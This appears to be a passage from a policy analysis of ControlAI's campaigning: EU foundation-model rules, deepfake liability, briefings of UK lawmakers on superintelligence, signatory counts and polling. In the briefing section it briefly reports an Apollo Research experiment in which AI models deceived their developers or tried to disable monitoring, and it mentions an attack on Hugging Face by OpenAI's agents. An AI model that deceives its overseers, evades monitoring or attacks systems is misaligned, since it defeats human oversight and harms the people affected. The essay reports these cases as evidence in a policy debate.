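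ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that an exemption would have left the most dangerous AI unregulated and small businesses liable for harm caused by models they had not built and could not inspect. ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll, this time in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and over 80 per cent wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. ControlAI also quoted an anonymous European Parliament official, who compared the exemption to a climate law that left out oil companies.

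In early December the negotiators agreed on special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of computing power. ControlAI later proposed the same threshold for training licences in Britain.

ControlAI says it "defeated" the exemption, but it had many allies. Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, wrote to the leaders of the three countries, and a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. The Future of Life Institute set out its objections in *Protect the EU AI Act*. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments in *EU* (2023) not to bow to the technology industry's claims. The European Parliament, one of the negotiating parties, had voted for rules on foundation models in June. ControlAI published its poll on 29 November, little more than a week before the deal. The poll may have helped, but the exemption would very probably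 have failed without it.

### Why ControlAI chose deepfakes

In December 2023 ControlAI turned to deepfakes, a harm already in the news. It defined them as voices, images or videos made with AI without the subject's consent that a reasonable person would take for real. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (ControlAI, 2024) says this definition excludes satire, memes and parody. But a convincing spoof of a politician would meet it, so a law would need to exempt such spoofs expressly.

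*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) gives the fullest version of the case. It reports that 99 per cent of the people in sexual deepfakes are women, and that victims describe extreme distress. It also describes a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It says that sexual deepfakes increased by over 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and deepfake fraud by 3,000 per cent, and that more than a third of businesses had encountered such fraud. Both fraud figures come from companies that sell identity checks, Onfido and Regula, and the 3,000 per cent rise means little without the number it started from. The harm to women and girls is well documented without such figures.

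*Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024), an article by ControlAI's policy analyst that the group paid a Scottish political magazine to publish, explains why ControlAI wanted to go beyond punishing users. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had more than 47 million views before social networks removed them. Punishing users would require the police to trace millions of people, many of them anonymous, whereas a small number of AI companies and cloud providers supply the technology.

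ControlAI cited polls in which 86 per cent of people in the UK and 89 per cent of Scottish adults supported a ban on deepfakes. The results are unsurprising, since few people would defend images made without the subject's consent. The polls did not measure how many of these supporters would make a cloud company liable for what its customers do.

### A fake phone call from the president

In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a voice like Joe Biden's discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Miotti and Wasil use the call to show how their law would work. The table applies their general rules to each participant, assuming that the caller used an online voice-cloning service.

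| Participant | Part in the call | When they would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Makes the fake recording | In every case, under both criminal and civil law |
| Model provider | Offers the voice-cloning service | If it did not take reasonable steps to monitor users, detect misuse and cut off offenders |
| Model developer | Trains the voice model | If it did not take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes, or users could easily get round its safeguards |
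| Compute provider | Rents out the computers that run the model | If it did not take reasonable steps to monitor how customers used them |

The same company often trains the model and runs the service, so it would have both sets of duties. The campaign statement on deepfakes also called for holding to account those who "facilitate" their spread. That would include social networks, which already have duties in Britain under the Online Safety Act 2023 and can be fined up to 10 per cent of global revenue for breaching them.

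Miotti and Wasil expected that under existing law only the creator of the Biden call would face consequences. The American communications regulator did fine the political consultant behind the call $6 million, but the phone company that carried it also agreed to pay $1 million. The phone company did not supply AI, so the gap in the law that Miotti and Wasil had identified remained.

Miotti and Wasil borrow the idea of liability for negligence from other industries. Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. Manufacturers of satellite-navigation chips must make them stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons. Some people instead propose watermarks, hidden signals that identify a picture or recording as the work of AI. Miotti and Wasil reply that a sexual deepfake still humiliates its subject when it carries a label, and cite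 research at Harvard in which a determined user could remove the marks. They answer the free-speech objection by pointing out that American law already restricts defamation and the copying of other people's work.

The proposal is much harder on software that people can download. OpenAI offered its image generator, DALL-E, through an online service and could block a user who misused it. The makers of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, cannot see how people use their copies or take those copies back. A developer that released a powerful model for download would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The law would therefore discourage, and might end, the free release of good image and voice models, including to artists and researchers who use them harmlessly.

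Even so, it would not achieve everything Miotti and Wasil say it would. They write that malicious users would have access only through supervised services, but they also admit that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, so anyone who kept a copy from 2024 could go on using it.

### Politicians, allies and an open letter

ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it persuaded 64 UK legislators to support a ban on deepfakes along the whole supply chain. Its published list ranges from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Miriam Cates on the Conservative right, and includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group offered MPs a draft amendment and a full private member's bill, which it had prepared with parliamentary lawyers.

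Kevin Stewart, a member of the Scottish Parliament who was on the list, lodged a motion supporting the campaign by name, and 18 colleagues backed it. In *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024), he calls for liability for "computer and service providers", which looks like a slip for the "compute providers" in Miotti and Wasil's paper. A second Scottish Parliament motion calls for obligations "throughout the supply chain", another of ControlAI's phrases. These motions are not binding, but they show that a group a few months old could get its wording into a parliament's records.

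ControlAI's role in the best-known open letter on deepfakes is less clear. The group published a statement, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, on 31 January 2024, and an open letter with the same title appeared about three weeks later. Verdict's *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* names Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as its lead author. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported that the letter had more than 850 signatories by 23 February.

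The letter asks governments to punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes. It would also make developers and distributors liable if users could bypass their safeguards too easily, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*. ControlAI had proposed almost the same test for developers in January, so it probably contributed the letter's title and some of its ideas, but the 850 signatures do not measure support for ControlAI itself.

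Two organisations also claim the leading role in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, a coalition formed that winter. ControlAI says it "spearheaded" the coalition. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched the campaign in February 2024 and names ControlAI as one supporter, alongside the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups. ControlAI did not lead the coalition alone, though it may have led the policy work.

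### The laws that followed

On 16 April 2024 Sunak's government announced that it would criminalise creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. ControlAI includes the announcement in its list of press coverage, but the UK Government's *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024) does not mention the group. It quotes an editor at Glamour magazine and Cally Jane Beech, a former television contestant who campaigned after her own experience of image abuse. The offence would have applied to people who made images maliciously, but not to the companies whose software they used. Digital Policy Alert's *Criminalisation of creation of sexually explicit deepfakes* records that the offence never took effect, because the bill that was to contain it fell when Parliament closed for the general election.

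The Labour government revived the plan, and the UK Government's *Government crackdown on explicit deepfakes* quotes another campaigner, Jess Davies. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. The Conservative peer Baroness Owen did the most in Parliament to bring this about, with her own private member's bill. She had also signed ControlAI's deepfake statement. However, the new offences apply to individuals, whereas ControlAI's distinctive demand was for action against suppliers.

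The Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes closer to that demand. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes them as tools that "can generate" such images, which might seem to include any general image model. The law firm Lawtons describes them much more narrowly, as software made for that use. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, though only some of its provisions took effect that June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes.

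Other campaigners have a better claim than ControlAI to credit for the nudification ban. Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, proposed one in 2024, and Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said the party would consider it, according to The Christian Institute's *Labour think tank backs ban on AI ‘nudification’ software*. When ministers announced the ban in December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, attributed it to months of campaigning by itself "and others". The foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) does not name ControlAI, but it quotes Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, who had signed ControlAI's deepfake statement while in opposition. Phillips had campaigned against the abuse of women for years, so she hardly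 needed ControlAI to persuade her.

The European Union has also amended its AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The Act mainly regulates those who sell or use AI systems, so the ban can reach suppliers, as ControlAI wanted. But ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes two years earlier. In *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* (2024), the Future of Life Institute had argued for criminal liability for the companies behind deepfake tools, as part of a different European law.

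Neither British Act makes cloud companies or developers of general models liable for negligence, which was the most ambitious part of ControlAI's plan. The new offences concern sexual images, so they would not apply to a British version of the Biden call.

### Leaving deepfakes behind

ControlAI says the deepfake campaign ended in June 2024 but doesn't explain why on its campaign pages. The general election is a likely reason. Sunak called it for 4 July, which ended the bills that ControlAI hoped to amend, and many of the group's supporters lost their seats. By November the group was briefing lawmakers about superintelligence.

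This quick change invites the criticism that ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes mainly as a route to its real concern. Miotti and Wasil's paper gives this view some support. They end by calling deepfakes one of the first clear cases of rapid AI progress threatening society, refer readers to their papers on extinction and a limit on computing power, and ask for guardrails against "ever-evolving threats from AI". They also wanted to make liable the same developers and cloud companies that *A Narrow Path* would license. A ban on deepfakes would have given the government a reason to start supervising these companies. ControlAI describes its coalition partners as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere", so it knew it was working with people who did not share its main worry.

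This did not require deceiving anyone. ControlAI had warned about extinction in the national press before it campaigned on deepfakes, and its proposals would have helped victims whatever it believed about superintelligence. The timing of its departure is harder to defend. ControlAI left just after the first attempt at a creation offence had failed, when victims still needed advocates in Parliament, and other campaigners finished the work.

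The deepfake campaign also introduced ControlAI to politicians whose support it would need later. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, signed the deepfake statement and now support the campaign on superintelligence, according to ControlAI. Alex Sobel was also among the 64 who signed.

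## Briefing lawmakers one at a time

When ControlAI returned to superintelligence in November 2024, it adopted a simple method. Its staff email a politician to ask for a meeting, explain why AI might cause human extinction, and then ask for a signature. ControlAI says its wider strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), began in March 2025, after a few months of trying the method on British lawmakers.

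### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, following *A Narrow Path*. They then inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and try to get each of them to take a position on the policies. For ControlAI, the relevant people include lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups.

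ControlAI calls the plan obvious and complains that nobody had genuinely tried it. Other groups had already lobbied governments about AI, as the Future of Life Institute did in Brussels, so the complaint is fair only if the plan means telling elected politicians, one after another, that AI might kill everyone, and asking them to take a public position.

In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger and believe in it, and that hardly any do. It therefore wants to spread awareness first, then win national laws, and finally build a coalition of countries that treats superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. An agreement that has to last for decades, while other countries are tempted to cheat, probably needs convinced leaders, even though politicians often pass laws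 on subjects they barely understand because their party or their experts tell them to.

Anyone may carry out the plan without ControlAI's permission, and Torchbearer Community trains volunteers with no lobbying experience to do it. In Britain, though, nearly all the results so far have come from ControlAI's staff.

### Getting a meeting

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes briefings she gave between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were with MPs, about as many with peers, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A colleague joined her for most of the briefings.

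She first looked for politicians who already had an interest in AI. There were few of them and finding them was slow, so she also wrote to people who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet her than she expected. Between 80 and 85 per cent of those she met knew AI mainly from occasional use of ChatGPT or something like it, for instance to help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Few offices can spare anyone to study AI, so a free 45-minute explanation is useful to them. Several politicians told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

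Her main advice to other campaigners is to keep writing. A politician who doesn't answer two emails may not have seen them. She says nobody has been angry with her for following up, and some have thanked her. At the end of a meeting she asks which colleagues might be interested and, if she cannot reach them herself, asks for an introduction. She has also won meetings by recognising politicians in the lobby and greeting them by name.

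Meetings take up little of the advisers' time. By early May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in Britain with about three full-time advisers, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a study by two members of Torchbearer Community. That is nine or ten a month for the team, or about six per adviser if two went to each one. Much of the job must therefore be writing, chasing replies and preparing, which includes looking up what a politician has said in Hansard, the official record of debates.

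### What ControlAI says in the room

García Martínez opens with the one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hands over the list of people who signed it. If she opened by claiming herself that AI could cause human extinction, a politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it with no authority of her own. She explains who Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As politicians read the list, some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then says that she too was surprised to find the people building AI among the signatories, and wondered what worried them.

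That question leads her to explain how developers make AI, which she sums up with *The Compendium*'s phrase "grown, not built". She supports this with Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. To illustrate the danger of losing control, she describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In staged situations, models pursuing a goal sometimes deceived their developers or tried to disable the monitoring. She often shows the report in The Times because the coverage suggests that the subject matters outside the laboratory.

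She also quotes the government to its own backbenchers. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. It is hard for a Labour MP to dismiss a Labour minister's public warning as science fiction.

The argument for regulation comes from other industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials, and aircraft makers must obtain a certificate before they carry passengers. García Martínez argues that AI is comparable to these industries and so should also have to meet strict safety standards. The comparison is the weak part of this argument, because engineers can identify and measure the forces on a bridge, whereas nobody has an agreed test for whether a very capable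 AI will stay under control. This is a reason for more caution, but it also means that a developer might be unable to pass the test however careful it was. Regulators also license bridges, drugs and aircraft rather than prohibit them, so the comparison can persuade a politician to support the campaign statement but is not enough to persuade them to support a ban.

The list of famous names has a similar limit. It is good evidence that worry about extinction is not confined to cranks, which is what busy politicians most need to know before appearing publicly with ControlAI. But it gives them little guidance on what to do, since the 2023 statement does not propose any law and the company heads who signed it kept building AI.

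García Martínez deliberately keeps her briefings simple, because a politician who supports the campaign will have to explain why to constituents and journalists, and may forget a technical argument within a week of being persuaded by it. She avoids words such as "frontier" and "jailbreaking", and keeps about 80 per cent of the pitch the same each time while trying out new material in the rest. She tests new arguments on politicians' staff, who ask more questions and are franker about what they have not understood. Politicians like the newspaper cuttings she shows them and, more often than not, ask to keep them.

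### Doubts and refusals

Some politicians suspect that company bosses exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that employees of AI companies have been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars for the same reason. This is a good reply because it shows that they mean what they say, though they could still be wrong.

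A more common obstacle is that politicians have not seen AI do anything impressive. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She found that real examples of worrying behaviour helped a little. There have been stronger examples since, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who supports the campaign, complained that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find any mention of it (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*).

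Other politicians believe that nothing can be done. They ask how governments that cannot keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something this powerful. García Martínez replies that this is why they should act before the technology exists, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. This explains when to act, but the politicians doubted whether the state can. A better answer would be that inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a video.

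One parliamentarian she briefed was confident that a company's board would stop any product that posed an unacceptable risk. She responds to such confidence by asking whether boards always prevent harm. She might mention OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, although the dispute was not about a dangerous product. Some politicians also assume that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. She explains that it would only have to conclude, correctly, that doing what its developer intended was not the best way to reach its own goal.

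None of this shows why particular politicians refused. García Martínez does not say how often she met each objection. Because politicians are too polite to tell her that a meeting wasted their time, she judges it by what they do next, such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. Some politicians may have fully agreed but still not signed. A minister could not sign without breaking with government policy, and an opposition spokesman might want to clear it with the party first.

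### What a signature means

A politician who is willing to sign sends ControlAI a short email, and the group puts their name and photograph on its website. The campaign statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories only report the opinion of Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which they can do truthfully whether or not they agree. They speak for themselves in the other two. In the second they make the statement's boldest claim, the warning about security, and in the third they request binding regulation.

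Signatories do not promise to vote for anything. The text does not define superintelligence, set a threshold for the "most powerful" systems or give a deadline. A politician could sign it and later support a law that only required companies to report their test results, or oppose one that went further.

García Martínez writes that signatories "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, and the 2025 impact report says they recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Both descriptions are accurate. But in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI describes them as recognising extinction risks from AI, which is more than the statement's first paragraph requires. Lgonza rates the statement as a demanding thing to ask of a politician. The word "extinction" does expose politicians to ridicule, and people told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strong,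 but signing is only a modest commitment to act.

### Who has signed

By the time ControlAI published the DIP, over 20 parliamentarians had signed in less than three months. The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, and ControlAI announced this to the press, as Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*. These are the published totals:

| Date | Signatories |
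|---|---|
| March 2025 | more than 20 |
| Early December 2025 | more than 100 |
| January 2026 | more than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| Late July 2026 | more than 125 |

Lgonza works out an average of about 94 a year, but the pace has slowed markedly. ControlAI gained roughly nine signatories a month between March and December 2025 and five a month from then until May. In August its home page still gave the figure as over 125. ControlAI had announced "100+" and "110+", so it would probably have announced 150 too, and growth since May looks slight. The easiest people to persuade may already have signed, and the advisers had by then begun working on amendments and a bill. Elections may also have removed some supporters from office.

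Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's public list in mid-May was five names shorter, with 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. One MP, Kim Johnson, appears on it twice. The missing five must all be Westminster parliamentarians, perhaps people who had agreed to sign but whose photographs were not yet online. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after lgonza's count, so the 25 Scottish and Welsh signatories had to win re-election or leave. The list still gave all of them their old titles.

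The campaign is cross-party, but some parties are much better represented than others. The MPs on the list are 25 from Labour, five from the Scottish National Party, four Greens, four from Plaid Cymru, three Conservatives, and one each from the Liberal Democrats, Alliance and the SDLP. The list includes every MP the Greens and Plaid elected in 2024, but only four from the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats combined, who won 121 and 72 seats at that election. Several of the Labour MPs, such as John McDonnell and Nadia Whittome, are on the left of the party and are used to disagreeing with its leaders. ControlAI's support is therefore weak in the parties most likely to lead the next government if Labour loses, the Conservatives and Reform UK, which has no MP on the list.

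The balance is different in the Lords, where more than a dozen Conservative peers have signed, along with two bishops and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service. Peers do not have to win elections and many have left party politics, so they are freer to take up an unusual cause. They also have time for it, but they cannot give ControlAI the majority it would need in the Commons.

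The best-known supporters give the campaign credibility because of their past jobs. Lord Browne was defence secretary under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and can speak about weapons that could destroy a country. Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI in Sunak's government, so he had seen the official advice and heard the companies' case before he signed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* mentions former defence and AI ministers near the top of its account of the December announcement. ControlAI lists such people first on its website, much as García Martínez hands over the 2023 list in meetings, because backbenchers run less risk of looking foolish if people like these have already signed.

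### Where the signatures came from

In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI claimed that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed had signed; García Martínez gives the rate as one in three. By the 2025 impact report, the figure was about one in two, and Lgonza puts it at 48.5 per cent.

ControlAI had 125 signatories, about 47 more than it would have had if 48.5 per cent of its 160 meetings had each produced a signature. The gap exists mainly because the rate counts only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. It excludes people who signed by email without a meeting and people who signed in person before their meeting started. Lgonza is therefore wrong to write elsewhere that the 125 "came from" the meetings. Mass emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten of the additional 47 signatories. Most of the remaining 40 or so probably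 signed after emailing with ControlAI's staff or hearing about the campaign from a colleague.

Even 78 may be slightly too high, because Lgonza's total of meetings includes a briefing for the prime minister's office, which could not produce a signature, and may include second meetings with people who had already signed. The total looks about right, since ControlAI separately says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians in Britain.

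Some of the people who needed no meeting may have already known ControlAI. Lgonza says the campaign began with no parliamentary contacts or prior relationships, but at least five supporters of the deepfake campaign, including McDonnell and Kevin Stewart, also signed the statement on superintelligence. ControlAI did have to start again with most of the Commons after the 2024 election.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two suggests that briefings became more persuasive. If García Martínez's 70 meetings were the first 70 of the 160, they would have brought in about 24 signatories, and the remaining 90 would have brought in 54, or 60 per cent. By then she had refined the pitch, AI was in the news more often, and other lawmakers had already signed. The real improvement was probably smaller, because anyone who took six months to sign would count as a signatory only in the later figure.

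Both rates describe politicians who had agreed to spend 45 minutes talking about AI with a stranger, and who were likely to be more open-minded than those who never replied. The impact report says ControlAI approached all UK lawmakers. Lgonza calculates that 8.9 per cent of parliamentarians have signed, but with around 800 peers, 650 MPs and 279 devolved members, the share is closer to 7 per cent. That is still striking for three advisers asking politicians to sign a statement about extinction.

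### After the signature

ControlAI hopes that signatories will go on to speak publicly and then to act in Parliament. Lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that followed briefings. If each came from a different signatory, about one in six had made one. In March 2026, 11 MPs put their names to an amendment that would create a last-resort shutdown power. Judging by the public record, then, most signatories have done nothing beyond signing. Many may have had no occasion to do more, because only a few debates and amendments on the subject have come up, and an MP with four staff and a constituency to look after will rarely create one. Sobel, however, followed the path ControlAI wants supporters to take. He signed the statement, worked with the group on the amendment and then introduced a bill.

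Collecting signatures without a meeting fits poorly with the theory behind the DIP. ControlAI argues that only deep awareness will make countries accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence. A lawmaker who reads a three-paragraph email and replies "yes" may have that awareness, but ControlAI can't tell. These signatures make the list longer, which helps with the press and with persuading other backbenchers, but the lawmakers who gave them are likely to be the first to withdraw them when a company or a whip objects.

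Another difficulty with such a mild statement is that journalists and campaigners attach different demands to the same list of names. Hersey described the lawmakers as asking the government to keep its promise to regulate, which is closest to the text. Digital Watch, covering the same announcement, reported that the campaign also wanted international limits on superintelligence, mandatory testing standards and a watchdog for AI in the public sector. Ahmed describes a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Readers could easily think that more than 100 politicians had endorsed all these demands.

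Baroness Berger, whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign through ControlAI, is a prominent supporter, but her priorities differ considerably from Miotti's. She warns of an existential risk and wants global regulation. But when she describes success, she starts with serious investment in Britain's own AI, so that the country no longer depends on American and Chinese models. She then asks for formal recognition of the threat, with guardrails. ControlAI doesn't object to investment in specialised AI, but it would have reason to object to a national programme to build rivals to the leading American models, because that would add a competitor to the race.

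Support for a ban itself is narrower. The September 2026 letter backing Sobel's bill had 70 signatories. A minister who wanted to play down the campaign could point out that, even if all of them had also signed the campaign statement, they would make up little more than half of its signatories. García Martínez tells other advocates never to hide a belief that AI could cause extinction, and ControlAI's aim was also clear to anyone who looked at its website before signing.

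ControlAI has had much less success in reaching ministers. Using official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI arm, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry groups together. The records understate ControlAI's access because they leave out meetings with ministers' advisers, and ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and presented a draft bill there. Companies may also meet ministers for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as plans for a new data centre.

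This may not have been ControlAI's choice. In the DIP it promised to ask the executive to take a position as well, and no published figure shows how many ministers it asked to meet. Backbenchers are easier to see and freer to sign, so a campaign that measures itself by signatures will tend to spend its time on backbenchers. Peter Kyle was the minister in charge of the technology department for most of the period that lgonza examined, and García Martínez was quoting Kyle's warning about losing control of AI in briefings to backbenchers.

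## Emails, polls, videos and advertising

ControlAI's advisers can tell MPs that famous scientists are worried, but MPs also want to know whether voters are. The group gives its supporters a quick way to write to their MPs, commissions opinion polls, and pays YouTube presenters to help recruit more supporters.

### Writing to an MP

A visitor to ControlAI's *Write to your MP* enters a postcode, and the website generates an email and sends it to the MP for that address. ControlAI's *Mail your MP* does the same with a paper letter. The postcode matters because MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents, and their offices may ignore messages from anyone else. Peers have no constituents, so these tools don't reach the peers who make up half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories.

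ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides an email for people outside Britain and the United States to copy. The email quotes the 2023 statement on extinction, objects that several of the largest AI companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, and urges the politician to call publicly for new laws and for a coalition "aimed at banning superintelligence". ControlAI also describes the British tool as a way to call for legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Constituents who use it therefore ask for more than the campaign statement does, though an MP can respond by signing the statement.

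ControlAI's *How to Help* calls the form the main action an individual can take. According to lgonza, the group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States, and the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026. Even if nobody wrote twice, roughly four in five of them had never written. Spread evenly, the emails come to about 15 for each MP over the whole campaign, few enough that a busy office could overlook them.

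Lgonza estimates that the emails alone produced five to ten signatories, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, whereas ControlAI's advisers have persuaded nearly half the politicians they briefed.

British emails are also a small part of the group's total. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), which Miotti posted on the forum LessWrong under his first name, Andrea, counts more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from over 30,000 people by January 2026, or more than five per person. Americans can each write to two senators and a representative, which would partly explain why the messages outnumber the people.

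ControlAI gives the emails more credit than lgonza does. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that growth became easier once the group had 40 to 50 supporters, partly because more constituents were writing in and MPs began to take more notice of the subject. The dates only partly fit this account. Emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025, when the list of signatories was also growing quickly, but the list grew more slowly in early 2026. Still, lgonza's estimate covers only people whom the emails persuaded without a meeting. An MP who had received a dozen emails may have been more willing to accept ControlAI's invitation, but nobody has measured that effect.

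### What Torchbearer volunteers do

Parliamentary staff quickly recognise template letters and generally take a letter more seriously if the constituent wrote it. A conversation is better still, and Torchbearer Community trains its volunteers to have them, using the same method as ControlAI's advisers.

Volunteers can get a meeting with their own MP much more easily than professional lobbyists can, because they are constituents, as a commenter points out under *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, the LessWrong copy of ControlAI's article. Most MPs hold regular surgeries, where local people can raise any problem. The commenter recommends Torchbearer and PauseAI to anyone who wants coaching first.

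Some volunteers also study whether the campaign works. Lgonza and a fellow member compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, declared a conflict of interest, and let ControlAI comment on the draft. They plan to study next how well the method has worked for volunteers and other organisations. That would be a useful test, because the success of ControlAI's briefings may depend heavily on a few skilled advisers.

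### What the polls asked

The group's main evidence about British opinion is a poll it commissioned from YouGov in January 2025. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article in TIME, reported that 60 per cent of respondents wanted to outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and that 87 per cent would make developers prove their systems safe before release. Only 9 per cent trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Miotti told the magazine that the public was "very clear" about wanting the government to keep its promises.

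Other organisations have since asked related questions without ControlAI's involvement. YouGov ran a survey in December 2025. In September 2026, Public First polled six countries for Politico, and Opinium polled British adults for the radio station LBC. IRTAFAX's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the dates and sample of the Politico poll, and Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives the British result. The Opinium figures come from LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, which does not state a sample size.

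| Poll | Dates | British sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| YouGov | December 2025 | 1,287 | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 29% very concerned, 45% somewhat |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | over 2,000 | AI is good enough, so pause to reduce the risks; or continue, for significant benefits | 51% for a pause |
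| Opinium for LBC | September 2026 | not stated | What should happen to the most powerful AI | 37% pause until there are stronger safeguards, 18% stop altogether |

None of the three independent questions is about a ban on superintelligence. They are good evidence that Britons worry about AI and that about half want development to pause or stop, but ControlAI still has to rely mostly on its own polls to show support for the ban itself. In an earlier survey, only 21 per cent of British adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea (Center for Data Innovation, 2024), but people can think the project unwise without wanting to make it a crime.

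The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of ControlAI's proposals in the group's poll, with 60 per cent support. *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists 76 per cent support for monitoring large computing clusters and 71 per cent for licences. Three in four respondents would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment, and 63 per cent would prohibit AI that improves itself. A global ban had also received 60 per cent support in the group's October 2023 poll, so more than a year of rapid progress in AI had apparently not changed many minds.

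### How far to trust the answers

The answers depend heavily on the options people are given. ControlAI's summary paraphrases its questions, but they seem to have asked people whether they supported or opposed one safety measure at a time, without mentioning its drawbacks. People tend to agree with proposals presented that way. When Opinium offered a pause as an option, only 18 per cent of respondents chose a complete stop.

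Public First's question has a different fault. It ties the pause to the claim that AI is already good enough, so someone who wanted better medical AI but also feared the risks would have struggled to answer. The same poll also asked about a trade-off. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), 53 per cent of Britons would accept their country falling behind in AI if that made it safer. This is stronger evidence for the campaigners than the 87 per cent who want proof of safety, because respondents had to accept a disadvantage in return.

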